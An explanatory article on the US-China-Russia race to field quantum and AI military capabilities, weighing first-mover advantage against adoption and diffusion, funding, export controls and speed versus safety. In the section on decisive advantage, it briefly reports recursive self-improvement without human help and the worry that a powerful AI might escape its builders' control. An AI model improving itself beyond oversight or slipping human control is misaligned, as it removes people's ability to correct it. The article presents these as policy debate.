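# The race to adopt quantum and AI military capabilities: lasting advantage, and speed against safety

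## What the technologies are and what it means to race for them

The race to adopt quantum and AI military capabilities is the competition among states, above all the United States, China and Russia, to equip their armed forces and intelligence services with these technologies before their rivals do. Alliances take part too, and NATO published a summary of its quantum strategy in January 2024. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks such as recognising images, planning or writing, now mostly by learning from data. Quantum technology consists of devices that control single atoms, electrons or particles of light and use their behaviour to compute, measure or send messages. Armed forces already use AI widely, but most quantum devices are still in laboratories or trials, so much of what officials say about them is forecast.

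Many of those officials justify haste by claiming that whoever comes first will stay ahead. Whether that is true depends on the technology and on what a country is first to do.

### Qubits, errors and the limits of the speed-up

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1, until someone measures it and gets one or the other. The weights are called amplitudes, and the square of an amplitude's size is the probability of the matching result. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of *n* zeros and ones. Ten qubits take 1,024 amplitudes, and fifty take so many that an ordinary computer would need more than 16 petabytes of memory just to store them, according to *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a primer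 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

A quantum computer gets its speed from interference. Each possible answer has an amplitude, which determines the probability of measuring it. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel as well as add, and a quantum algorithm is a sequence of steps that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel while those of right answers build up. Holding all the answers in superposition would not be enough to find a right answer, because a measurement returns only one of them, at random, according to those probabilities.

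That trick needs a problem with some structure to exploit. Factoring large numbers, the task whose difficulty protects the widely used RSA encryption, has such structure because it reduces to finding the period of a repeating sequence, which interference does very well. Shor's algorithm works this way and is exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Simulating molecules and materials is also promising, since they obey quantum rules themselves. Searching an unsorted list is a much weaker case. Grover's algorithm cuts the search from *n* steps to about √*n*, so a trillion items would take roughly a million steps. But each quantum step is slow and error-prone, and Krelina judges that for many real problems this speedup does not make up for the overheads.

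A full-scale quantum computer could therefore run any calculation an ordinary computer can, but there would be no point in using it for most of them. Krelina expects it to speed up particular subtasks while an ordinary computer does most of the work. Military wish-lists tend to be more ambitious. In *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Federici (2025) lists code-breaking, logistics, wargaming and even predicting where a conflict might break out as uses of quantum computers. There is a known quantum algorithm for breaking codes, but not for predicting wars.

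The other obstacle is error, because stray heat, vibration or electromagnetic noise can destroy a superposition in an instant. Ordinary computers guard against errors by keeping copies, but quantum physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Quantum error correction instead spreads the state of one reliable "logical" qubit across many error-prone "physical" qubits through entanglement, a link between particles that makes the results of measuring them correlate. The machine then repeatedly checks groups of physical qubits for consistency. These checks show where an error has occurred without exposing the stored information, which would destroy it.

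The surface code, a standard error-correction scheme, needs hundreds to thousands of physical qubits for each logical one, though IBM claims that its own newer code is 10 to 14 times more efficient. Error correction also works only if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold, because above it the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code removes. Google reported in December 2024 that it had got below that threshold, with its logical qubit becoming more reliable as the team added physical qubits. A computer that can keep correcting errors through long calculations is called fault-tolerant, and the US Department of Energy still describes the first scientifically useful one as a goal for 2028.

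Headline qubit counts need careful reading for the same reason. Federici's November 2025 survey includes an Atom Computing machine with 1,180 physical qubits and a Quantinuum and Microsoft machine with 12 logical qubits. The logical qubit count is the better guide to progress towards long calculations. Claims that quantum computers outperform ordinary ones have also tended to weaken over time. In 2019 Google announced a calculation that it said would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years, but IBM researchers soon argued that a better conventional method would need only days. Google's later demonstrations have looked more convincing, but in July 2025 Krelina could still find no practical application, commercial or scientific, in which a quantum computer beat an ordinary one.

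### Sensors, links and who is ahead

Quantum sensors exploit the same fragility that causes problems in quantum computers, because an atom that reacts to the slightest disturbance is good at detecting disturbances. In atom interferometry, lasers split and recombine the waves of very cold atoms, and the resulting pattern shifts with acceleration or rotation. An aircraft or submarine could use these shifts to track its position without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. Other quantum sensors measure time, gravity, magnetic fields or radio waves. Krelina places sensing closer to field use than the other branches, although as of mid-2025 nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete quantum inertial navigation system, only its parts.

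Quantum communication sends information in the quantum states of single particles of light. Its main product so far is quantum key distribution, in which two parties use these particles to agree on a secret key and then encrypt their messages conventionally. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, and the parties notice. Post-quantum cryptography, by contrast, is new mathematics for ordinary computers, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers.

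Which country leads in quantum technology depends on the branch. China leads by a wide margin in quantum communication. According to Federici, by August 2025 its network stretched over 10,000 kilometres, with 145 backbone nodes, and reached 80 cities in 17 provinces. But the encryption keys travel through relay stations that decrypt and re-encrypt them, so whoever controls a station can read them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems, and the United States has put its main effort into post-quantum cryptography instead. Whether China's lead puts the United States at a meaningful disadvantage depends on whether the NSA is right.

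The United States leads overall in quantum computing and is pursuing more kinds of hardware than China. Federici puts China near parity in superconducting machines and ahead in boson sampling, a light-based technique that suits only a narrow range of problems. He also warns that most Chinese results lack independent replication. The commission he works for assumes that China is hiding its most advanced code-breaking efforts. Its wording makes clear that it adopted this presumption for a policy recommendation, but the presumption is easy to mistake for a finding.

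Sensing is the hardest branch in which to rank countries because it covers several separate devices. Federici reports that experts think the United States leads, especially in the sensors the Pentagon wants most, and that Chinese work remains largely in the laboratory. But in late 2024, researchers at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, thought China seemed closer than the United States to deploying some types.

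### What armed forces mean by AI

"Military AI" covers systems that have little in common beyond the software methods behind them. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or courses of action, and a human decides. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, is a well-known early example. The value of such a system depends on its input data and on how carefully staff check its output.

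An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, does this without machine learning by circling over an area and diving on any radar that switches on. Newer AI lets such weapons recognise a target that isn't transmitting, such as a parked vehicle, even after jamming has cut the link to the operator.

In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws, write code that exploits them and watch networks for intruders. Attackers and defenders can use the same tool, because a newly found flaw can be either exploited or repaired. Language models also do staff work, such as summarising intelligence reports, translating, and drafting orders and plans. This is the least dramatic use but may become the most widespread, and it uses the same general-purpose models that companies sell to other customers.

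AI is easier for a rival to copy than quantum technology. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied, stolen or, if the developer publishes it, downloaded, whereas a quantum computer needs lasers, vacuum chambers or refrigerators working near absolute zero, along with specialists to keep it running. Federici observes a similar divide in Chinese policy, since Beijing has supported open AI systems while keeping most of its quantum research secret.

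### Inventing, fielding and using well

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from fielding a capability before rivals do. It is lasting only if it remains after they catch up. The term is ambiguous because a country can be first in at least three ways: inventing a technology, getting it into service, and using it well. Quantum key distribution shows that a country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. Charles Bennett of IBM and Gilles Brassard of the University of Montreal published the first scheme for it in 1984, but China built the largest network. If the NSA's doubts about the technology are sound, the country that has gained most in security may be one that spent its money on better software.

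Adoption and diffusion happen between these stages. Adoption turns a technology into something that armed forces use, through procurement, data, training, doctrine and organisation. Diffusion is the technology's spread to other states by copying, purchase, theft or independent invention. A country that invents a technology first can still lose its lead through slow adoption at home, fast diffusion abroad, or both. Federici is talking about fielding when he writes that the first country to deploy viable quantum technologies at scale will have a "durable first-mover advantage". His reason is that quantum engineering requires solving new and varied problems, while other fields refine what already exists. This explains why it is hard to be first, but not how long the second country would need to catch up.

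Racing can also change what rivals do. In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, one state's steps to feel safer make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Krelina notes that China has indicated plans for arrays of quantum magnetometers along its coast to watch the South China Sea. China may see this as guarding its home waters, but a country that sends submarines there would see a threat. If those submarines carry nuclear missiles, the sensors threaten that country's ability to strike back after an attack. This can happen even if the sensors don't work very well, as long as the other side fears they will.

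### The programmes and the money

The largest recent American step came on 21 May 2026, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent for $2.013 billion in incentives to nine quantum companies. In return, the government takes a minority, non-controlling share in each. The $2.013 billion is the amount of funding, not the value of the government's shares. Two of the companies are foundries, which make chips and wafers. Of these, IBM was to receive $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million. The other seven build several competing types of quantum computer.

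Most of the money in the May letters of intent, which were not yet contracts, has since become firm. Commerce signed final awards worth up to $775 million with five of the companies on 8 September (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). IBM's new foundry company, Anderon (2026), announced its final $1 billion award eight days later, and Atom Computing's final award of up to $100 million followed on 13 November (NIST, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*). Those seven awards total up to $1.875 billion. The remaining $138 million in the May letters was for two smaller firms, Infleqtion and Diraq.

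Officials present the package as a portfolio of approaches, which makes sense while nobody knows which hardware will work best. Advisers to the Department of Energy reported in September 2026 that it was still too early to commit to one approach, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE's Dario Gil Highlights Quantum Computing Roadmap Report* (2026). But about half the money goes to IBM's foundry, whose first business is making wafers for superconducting quantum computers.

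On 22 June, a month after the May announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on quantum innovation and a companion order on moving federal systems to post-quantum encryption. The first order, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), creates a national effort to deliver at least one machine able to "initiate the era of quantum-enabled scientific discovery" to an Energy Department site. It gives no year for delivery, although news reports, including those of Mint and Semafor, described it as seeking a scientific-grade quantum computer by 2028. That date came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, who said before the signing that the computer could be complete by 2028, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. The Department of Energy adopted the same target a day after the signing, in a programme called Quantum Genesis, according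 to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

The only 2028 deadline in the order is for military sensors. The order gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 60 days to pick at least three quantum sensor projects, aiming to field them by 30 September 2028.

Funding for the computer is less certain than the publicity implied. The Energy Department opened a competition in September 2026 for machines with at least 100 logical qubits, with up to $215 million in planned funding. Only $2.5 million of that was in the 2026 budget, and the rest depends on Congress, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems*. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* quotes Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, as saying the aim was to make the United States "the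 first nation to demonstrate this capability". In the terms used above, that is a race to invent. A machine with 100 or even 200 logical qubits could do useful chemistry but would fall well short of published estimates of what it takes to break today's encryption. Quantum companies told Semafor that the June order had not materially changed how they operate.

China's spending is much harder to estimate. The most useful figure is $15.3 billion in announced public investment, compared with $7.7 billion for the United States, $11.7 billion for the European Union with Norway and Switzerland, and $1.83 billion for Russia. Krelina takes these numbers from a mid-2025 count by the consultancy Qureca, which put the world total at $55.7 billion. Mint also gives an estimate of over $15 billion for China.

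These are announcements, which may cover different spans of years and may never turn into spending. For the United States, one can check them against budgets. Federici puts federal spending on quantum research from the end of 2018 through fiscal 2024 at about $5.1 billion. No comparable public account exists for China. In March 2025 Beijing announced a state venture fund of one trillion renminbi ($138 billion) for quantum technology, AI, hydrogen energy and other fields, and any estimate of the quantum share is guesswork.

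A comparison of public money also leaves out much of the American effort. US quantum firms raised about $4.9 billion in venture capital between 2012 and 2024, and that excludes what IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon spend on their own laboratories. In China, Alibaba and Baidu have closed their quantum groups, and the state provides most of the funding. The two-to-one ratio in announced funds therefore probably overstates the gap in resources. It also doesn't show who is ahead, since by Federici's account China trails in two of the three branches despite having announced twice as much money.

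The public record on military AI contains more aims than budgets. The Chinese State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called for using AI in command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The Pentagon's AI strategy dates from January 2026.

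Russia has fewer resources and has concentrated on drones and other uncrewed systems. Its 2019 national AI strategy is largely civilian, but the defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022, and in December 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a separate branch of unmanned forces. Vladimir Putin made the best-known statement about the competition in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People who quote it usually leave out what he said next, which was that nobody should hold a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew if it became the leader.

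## The view that the first to field them keeps the advantage

Hardly anyone disputes that a country would gain from being the first to build a quantum computer big enough to break RSA and similar encryption, or a much more capable military AI. Many American officials, analysts and company heads make the stronger claim that the leader could use its head start to stay ahead.

### The case for "Quantum First"

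In November 2025, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published two documents that make this claim about quantum technology. In a staff paper, Federici writes that whoever gets to a code-breaking machine first "could lock in irreversible strategic superiority". The Commission published the paper with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily endorse the conclusions. The Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which all 12 members voted to approve, is more cautious. It says that being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences", and that the leader in quantum and AI would gain a "likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting".

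One of the report's ten main recommendations is that Congress set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with the aim of building quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the Commission wants "significant funding" for scalable machines, secure communications and post-quantum cryptography. It also wants a software institute so that American hardware becomes useful early.

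Of the three fields, only cryptography fits a claim of irreversible loss. A country that comes second in designing drugs or batteries can usually buy them or make its own. The recommendation contains no estimate of when China might have a code-breaking machine. Because the Commission presumes that China is hiding its work, a lack of visible Chinese progress can never count as evidence against the deadline.

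Supporters of this view most often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. *The Urgency of the Quantum Computing Race With China* (Beaver and Eichholz, 2023), a Heritage Foundation commentary, compares the quantum race to the Manhattan Project and concludes that the United States must have the technology "in hand before China does". But the bomb is a weak precedent for a lasting advantage, because the American monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Anyone who expects a quantum or AI lead to last longer needs to explain how being ahead would help a country stay ahead.

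### Reading a rival's secrets

On this view, the first country to build a code-breaking quantum computer would keep its advantage through intelligence. A spy service can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until such a machine exists, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Federici writes that China is already doing this. Two years earlier, Beaver and Eichholz reported only that analysts speculated about it. Outsiders can't easily check, because recording traffic leaves little trace. Once the machine worked, its owner could decrypt the stored traffic and read any new traffic that still used the old encryption. Federici expects this to give the first country "an unparalleled advantage in intelligence".

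He doesn't explain how good intelligence becomes a lasting lead, but the steps are easy to infer. A government that reads its rival's messages learns how far the rival's quantum and weapons programmes have got, which approaches have failed and what the rival would concede in a negotiation. It can direct its own research accordingly and prepare countermeasures early. It also has good reason to keep its access secret, so that the rival continues to trust the broken encryption.

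This argument assumes that the rival still protects its important secrets with the old encryption when the quantum computer arrives, that the rival doesn't find out about the machine, and that messages recorded years earlier are still worth reading. The obvious objection is that countries can switch to post-quantum cryptography, for which the United States has had official standards since 2024. A country that has finished switching has little new traffic for the machine to read.

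Kop and Federici (2026) answer in *Before Q-Day* that the switch to new encryption will be slow. They write that past changes of encryption have taken a decade or more, and that the deadlines in the June 2026 executive order on encryption bind only federal systems, while the government merely encourages banks, utilities and hospitals to act. New encryption also cannot protect data that spies have already recorded. Estimates of how many qubits a quantum computer would need to break current encryption are falling, which leaves less time to switch.

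This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. How long the advantage lasts now depends on how quickly the victim replaces its encryption, and a country can protect its future messages without building a quantum computer. "Quantum First" includes money for that defence, but a country could be the first to build the machine without being the first to protect itself from it, or the reverse.

### AI that builds better AI

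The equivalent argument for AI is that a good system can help build a better one. Specialists call this recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note on American technology controls, treats it as a matter of degree. Developers have long used AI to write code and tune chip operations. The full form, in which models build their successors without human help, "is not yet possible but may be nearing". Once AI could do AI research as well as people, a developer could run many fast copies at once, and the improved AI they produced would do the next round of research even faster.

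Federici extends the idea to quantum technology, writing that nations combining it with AI-driven research "will compound their advantages exponentially". But compounding does not by itself make a lead grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every six months. The leader stays twice as capable as the follower and six months ahead.

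If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the delay is still six months, but the leader may fit two doublings into it, and later four, so its lead grows from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold. The argument depends on this pattern. It also depends on the leader doing something decisive within those six months, because after that the follower has the same system.

The mechanism therefore depends on AI research speeding up without hitting another limit, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. Rhodium Group describes a split over whether full self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have only gradual effects. The AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of strict technology export controls expect a decisive lead. Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia, treats self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. Both companies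 have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia has sold them chips.

Followers also have an advantage, because they can learn from the leader. The ChinaTalk article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. They can train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and reuse methods that American laboratories have already proved. The article estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

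People who hold this view reply that the United States should cut off Chinese developers' access to whatever they are learning from. AI that improves itself inside a closed laboratory might also leave rivals less to copy. If ChinaTalk's figures are right, stopping all copying would roughly double the American lead, but China would still be little more than a year behind.

### Data, standards and suppliers

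Using a system produces information about how well it works. In its issue brief *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), the Commission argues that developers have largely exhausted the open web as training material, so the advantage now lies in "enterprise, operational, and physical-world data that cannot be scraped". The brief is about commerce, but the argument extends easily to military software. A force that uses target-recognition software every day collects examples of the software's mistakes, new camouflage and the effects of jamming. It can retrain the software on these examples, which a rival that hasn't fielded a system doesn't have.

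Data gathered in use gives a lasting lead only if it is hard to get by other means and stays useful as opponents change their tactics. The Commission's own *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) gives reason to doubt the first condition, in a chapter title that lists China's ways of acquiring data as "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize". A defender of the view could answer that stolen data is older, while a force using its systems keeps gathering more. But that advantage goes to the force that uses its systems most, which may not be the one that fielded them first. The argument also adds little in the case of code-breaking, because a quantum computer doesn't get better at breaking codes by breaking more of them.

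A leader might also become a supplier that others cannot do without. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this argument about China's open-weight AI models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and adapt them. Its joint report of November 2026 calls their release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and says China has begun to profit from it. The committee cites the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE as a precedent. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

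This mechanism depends on how difficult or expensive it is to switch suppliers. A late but cheap supplier can still win this contest. Huawei and ZTE got into those networks by charging less, and the committee gives cost and near-frontier performance as reasons why American firms use Chinese models. Users also depend less on the supplier of an open-weight model than on the supplier of a telephone network, because they hold their own copy and the supplier can't switch it off. The committee responds that much of the use is hard to track, and that the models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

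Encryption standards are a weaker example of first-mover advantage. Federici expects the leader in quantum computing to have an outsized influence on how the digital economy encrypts its data. But the US standards agency published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, before anyone had a machine that could break the older encryption, so setting the standards didn't require building such a machine first.

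### Keeping a rival from catching up

A leader can also try to hold its rival back. In AI, this mostly means restricting compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a strong new Chinese model made chip controls "even more existentially important". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes his fear that China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

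In 2025 the Commission proposed that Washington go further by barring exports of certain chips and offering others to China only for rent through the cloud. Renting also carries risks. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission's next annual report found Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this.

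The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei will reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Rhodium Group finds a much smaller gap when it compares all the compute in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including chips they smuggle in or rent abroad. It projects the ratio under two policies.

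| Policy | US-to-China compute ratio, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent American compute to Chinese firms | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls help in every case, but by 2030 the ratio is five to one both under strict controls with fast Chinese growth and under rented compute with slow growth. The policy's lasting effect therefore depends on China being unable to build a large chip industry of its own. Huang objects that controls give China more reason to try, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Defenders of controls reply that chips and chipmaking tools are where China is weakest. Washington can't fully pursue both policies, because the chips that would make China dependent would also help it catch up.

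### From a long lead to a decisive one

The boldest version of the view is about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Two 2024 essays spread the idea, according to Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis in early 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. The Commission's 2024 annual report then asked Congress for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people.

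*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. The reasoning is that such AI would then improve itself, leading to rapid progress in science and weapons and finally to a lead that no rival could resist.

Mateusz breaks this argument into several claims: that such an AI is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can build it soon enough, and that racing for it is still the best policy once other countries respond. He particularly doubts that the United States can build it in time. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get its way, and its lead over China is far smaller. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in AI models would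 become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he adds, it isn't clear that the United States would still control it.

Nuclear weapons pose the hardest problem. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon in one strike, or stop nearly all those that survived, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could add decoys, randomise its procedures or disconnect its systems from outside networks.

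This objection applies only partly to Amodei's version, which relies on economic offers as well as force and doesn't require disarming anyone. But the advantage he describes is a strong bargaining position, which is much less than Bostrom's decisive advantage. This more modest claim is easier to believe, but it is a weaker reason to treat second place as a catastrophe.

### Why second place looks worse than haste

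Holders of the view accept that hurrying is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. The Pentagon's slogan "speed wins" reflects a similar judgement. The reasoning behind the view is a comparison of the loss from coming second (*L*) with the harm from an accident (*H*). If hurrying raises the chance of coming first by *p* and the chance of an accident by *q*, it is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *qH*. For example, if coming second were ten times as bad as an accident, raising the chance of coming first by one percentage point would justify raising the chance of an accident by almost ten points.

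The argument therefore depends on *L* being very large, which it is only if the winner's lead lasts. The comparison also assumes that a country can recover from its accidents, and that hurrying still improves its chances after the rival has hurried too. It assumes that the rival wants the same prize as well, but RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Beijing's discussion of AI focused less on a race to AGI than on economic and industrial uses. Mateusz notes that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the Commission's 2024 proposal for citing no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Advocates usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did.

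Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got and each may misjudge the other. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Her argument doesn't depend on the winner's lead lasting, but it does depend on openness, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that benefits code-breaking.

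Amodei has moved some way from simply preferring speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he still warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but he also called building it too fast "reckless" and urged developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legal limits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, one of these is an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

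He wants chip controls to continue alongside these limits, partly because two or three such waits could use up a lead of six or seven months if China did not slow down as well.

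## The view that leads fade and the best adopter wins

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but did not make the best use of it. Its admirals had built their careers on battleships, and they wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and used carriers as floating airfields whose planes could attack on their own. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case to warn the United States about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He and others think that most technological leads are short and that whoever uses a technology best gains more than whoever had it first.

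### Money and organisation

Horowitz's explanation is adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory predicts which states will adopt a military innovation, and how fast it will spread, from how much money and organisational change adoption requires. The money required depends on the price of the hardware and on whether a commercial market already pays for the underlying technology. The organisational change is greater if a force must recruit, train and fight differently, and especially if the innovation threatens the officers with the most prestige.

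A high price keeps poorer states from adopting a military innovation, which helps rich states stay ahead. An innovation that requires reorganisation can hurt the leader most, because a force that is already winning sees little reason to change. If an innovation is cheap and requires little reorganisation, it spreads quickly and the first user gains little.

Carrier warfare requires a great deal of money and extensive reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed. Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* recounts that most countries never tried, and that many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers instead. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal of money but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. They then became cheaper to build as knowledge spread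 and more scientists gained experience. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on an alliance with the United States instead.

Organisational capacity is the weaker half of the theory, because it is hard to measure until a force has tried to change. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he treated a group's age as a sign of rigidity. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argued in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange that size would be a better measure. Neither measure would help much in predicting whether the American or the Chinese air force will adapt faster to AI.

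### Different predictions for AI and code-breaking

In one of two possible futures Horowitz describes for AI, military uses stay close to commercial ones. The same kind of software can tag holiday photographs and pick out vehicles in drone video, and companies everywhere have a profit motive to copy it. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it. Military AI would then spread quickly, and the first country to field it would not stay ahead for long.

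In the other future, the most important uses have no civilian counterpart. One example may be software that coordinates ships, aircraft and drones in battle at machine speed. It would have to withstand jamming and deception, and rivals could not buy most of it on the open market. High training costs would also slow the spread of AI, although open-weight models reduce that effect.

Some uses of AI also disrupt a military organisation more than others. Project Maven's software for sorting drone footage was fairly easy to adopt because it doesn't threaten any pilot's career, whereas replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would. Horowitz points to the US Navy's decision not to develop an armed, stealthy drone from its experimental X-47B, which could land itself on a carrier. The navy instead bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets. If he is right, the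 United States will be quick to adopt AI that helps its existing forces and slow to adopt AI that replaces them.

Horowitz's article does not cover quantum computing, but his rules suggest a different result there, with nuclear weapons a closer precedent than carriers. A code-breaking quantum computer would be very expensive and need rare specialists. It would require little reorganisation, because an intelligence agency that already intercepts and stores encrypted messages could use the machine for one more step in that work.

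| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, then falling | Low | A small group of owners that grows slowly |
| Carrier warfare | Very high | Very high | Few adopters, while others build counters |
| AI close to commercial software | Low to run, often high to train | Low if it helps existing units, high if it replaces them | Fast spread, with the best user ahead |
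| AI with purely military uses | High | Often high | Slower spread and a bigger gain for the first user |
| Code-breaking quantum computer | Very high | Low | Slow spread, mostly among rich states |

The prediction for quantum computers should only partly reassure Washington. Their high cost would keep most countries out, but China can afford one and has the agencies to use it. Defending against a quantum computer is mainly an organisational problem, because thousands of separate bodies have to replace their old encryption. The best adopter in code-breaking may therefore be the country that finishes replacing its encryption first.

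### Spreading a technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar idea to whole economies. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which have many uses and keep improving. He argues that a great power rises by spreading such a technology widely through its economy, even if another country invented it.

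Germany had celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics while American businesses of all kinds were adopting computers. Ding attributes much of the difference to education that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He therefore thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy.

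Critics doubt that Ding's argument helps governments much. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a published exchange with his reviewers, Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objects that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians plan for. Ding replies that patent records can give early clues and that his work at least shows what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

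Ding's argument is about economic growth and doesn't automatically apply to war. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding 2023). But he and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, had already tried to extend it to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021), which uses the electrification of warfare as its test case.

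Electricity took a long time to change armies and factories. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a factory's central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Armed forces found uses for electricity one at a time, in searchlights, telegraphs, gun control and radio. Ding and Dafoe date the end of that process to the Second World War.

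Being first to use a technology does not guarantee a lasting advantage. Russian forces pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, during the war with Japan, but Russia lacked the engineers and electrical industry to build on this. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

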